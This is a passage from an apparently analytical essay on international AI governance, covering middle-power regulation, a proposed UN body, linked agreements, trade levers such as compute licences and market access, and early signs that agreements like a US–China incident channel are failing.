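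The middle powers have good reasons to want this, but they would struggle to do it. They hold less than 18% of the compute, and many depend on the United States for defence, chips or both. Washington could offer each member a separate deal or threaten it with tariffs, and the first to give in would lose least. Together, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could seriously slow chip production, but doing so would harm their own companies and invite retaliation from the United States and China.

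The analyst Anton Leicht thinks middle powers can't restrain frontier developers even with ordinary regulation, and should concentrate on how people use the models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* partly supports him. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law, and no jurisdiction except the EU required a developer to evaluate its model. But it also concludes that these governments can close many of the gaps at home without waiting for an international deal. For example, a country can impose reporting duties on any company that sells there.

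### All states through the United Nations

China and Russia want the UN at the centre of AI governance, and the Finnish and Norwegian proposal would eventually give it a central role too. Finland and Norway are asking UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when AI reaches certain capabilities. Støre compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

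*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. India would probably reject a version with the nuclear treaty's unequal terms, but might accept one closer to the chemical weapons treaty.

In the best case, a UN agreement would reach places that smaller groups miss, such as Malaysia's data centres, and would look fair to countries that had no part in earlier talks. The main objection is that the United States, which has most of the compute, opposes UN control. Another, raised by Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, is that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He would rather see governments enforce existing laws, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions, according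 to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

Eight countries, led by the United States, drafted the IAEA's statute. The group then grew to 12, including the Soviet Union and India, before 81 countries approved the text in 1956. The UN may likewise be a better place to expand an AI agreement than to start one.

### A different group for each promise

Governments can take more than one route. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) recommended separate but linked agreements on individual greenhouse gases instead of one treaty for everything. The same approach suits AI because different commitments need different partners.

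The United States and China should first negotiate over incident warnings and military decisions, because a misunderstanding between them would be the most dangerous. Allies should start with tests of AI systems' hacking and weapons skills, which they can share more safely with each other than with rivals. The EU and other middle powers can lead on reporting duties, which they can impose without anyone else's permission. A limit on training would have to begin with the United States and China, but they should bring in India and the chip-making countries before they settle the text.

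### What governments can trade

China wants access to advanced chips more than anything else the United States could offer. But the United States couldn't take delivered chips back if China later dropped its safety promises. Licences for rented compute would be safer to trade, because the United States could grant them for a year and renew them only if China had kept its side. If Congress permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips, the president would have less to offer but could more credibly refuse to sell those chips.

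**Market access.** The EU can make safety a condition of selling there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes a dispute about whether such conditions change what companies do elsewhere. One view is that they don't, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. The other is that they do, because the EU's Code of Practice applies to the model itself and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second view seems stronger for frontier models, as long as their developers still want to sell in the EU.

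Trade restrictions can also keep members in an agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 bans trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, and Barrett reports that this worked. The threat was believable because members feared that production would otherwise move to countries outside the agreement. Data centres could move too, so members of an AI agreement would have their own reasons to keep chips from countries that refused to join. The Protocol also paid poorer countries' costs, which made the threat look fairer.

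**Shared benefits.** The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will share the gains and respect the other's sovereignty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Suppose the value each government places on its share is proportional to the share's square root, so that extra power matters less the more it has. A country with an 80% chance of winning would then accept any guaranteed share above 64%, and its rival would accept anything above 4%. Those minimums add up to 68%, which leaves 32% to bargain over.

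A promise of benefits at the end of the race would be hard to believe, because the winner would have no reason to keep it and nobody could force it to. Smaller benefits along the way, such as joint medical research or access to new models, would be more credible.

A government with a skilled testing institute can offer training and software to governments without one. Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to explore sharing their testing methods, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such help costs little and would be useful to India, but Britain couldn't safely offer its best hacking tests to Russia or China.

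### How failure shows early

An agreement can be in trouble long before anyone breaks it. Four warning signs are easy to check from outside: the parties publish different texts, nobody names a contact, no law requires companies to report, and no date is set.

| Agreement | One common text? | Named contact? | Law requiring companies to report? | Date for action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | No, two separate accounts | None announced | Not at federal level in the US, and only in part in China | None |
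| San Francisco Declaration | Yes | None reported, though five working groups are planned | Outside its subject | None reported |
| Finnish and Norwegian call | Yes | None reported | In the EU, but rarely elsewhere | None reported |
| Paris call by governments and companies, 9 November 2026 | Yes | None reported | No, the companies volunteer | None |

The incident channel shows all four signs. It was still not working in mid-November, and the two governments relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The allies also disagreed about whether to say "AI" or "super intelligence", but they handled this problem better by signing a single text and putting the difference in a footnote.

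In Paris, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, promised to disclose known risks and to have ways of interrupting their models. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Setting a date is not enough. Barrett criticises the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change for focusing on targets and timetables while giving little thought to how to keep countries in the treaty or enforce its limits. AI negotiators could make the same mistake by announcing when a reporting channel will open without requiring any company to use it.

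The signs also appear at different times. Anyone can compare the published texts on the day of the announcement, and governments that mean to act can name their contacts within weeks. A reporting law takes longer, so the early sign is a bill in the next legislative session.
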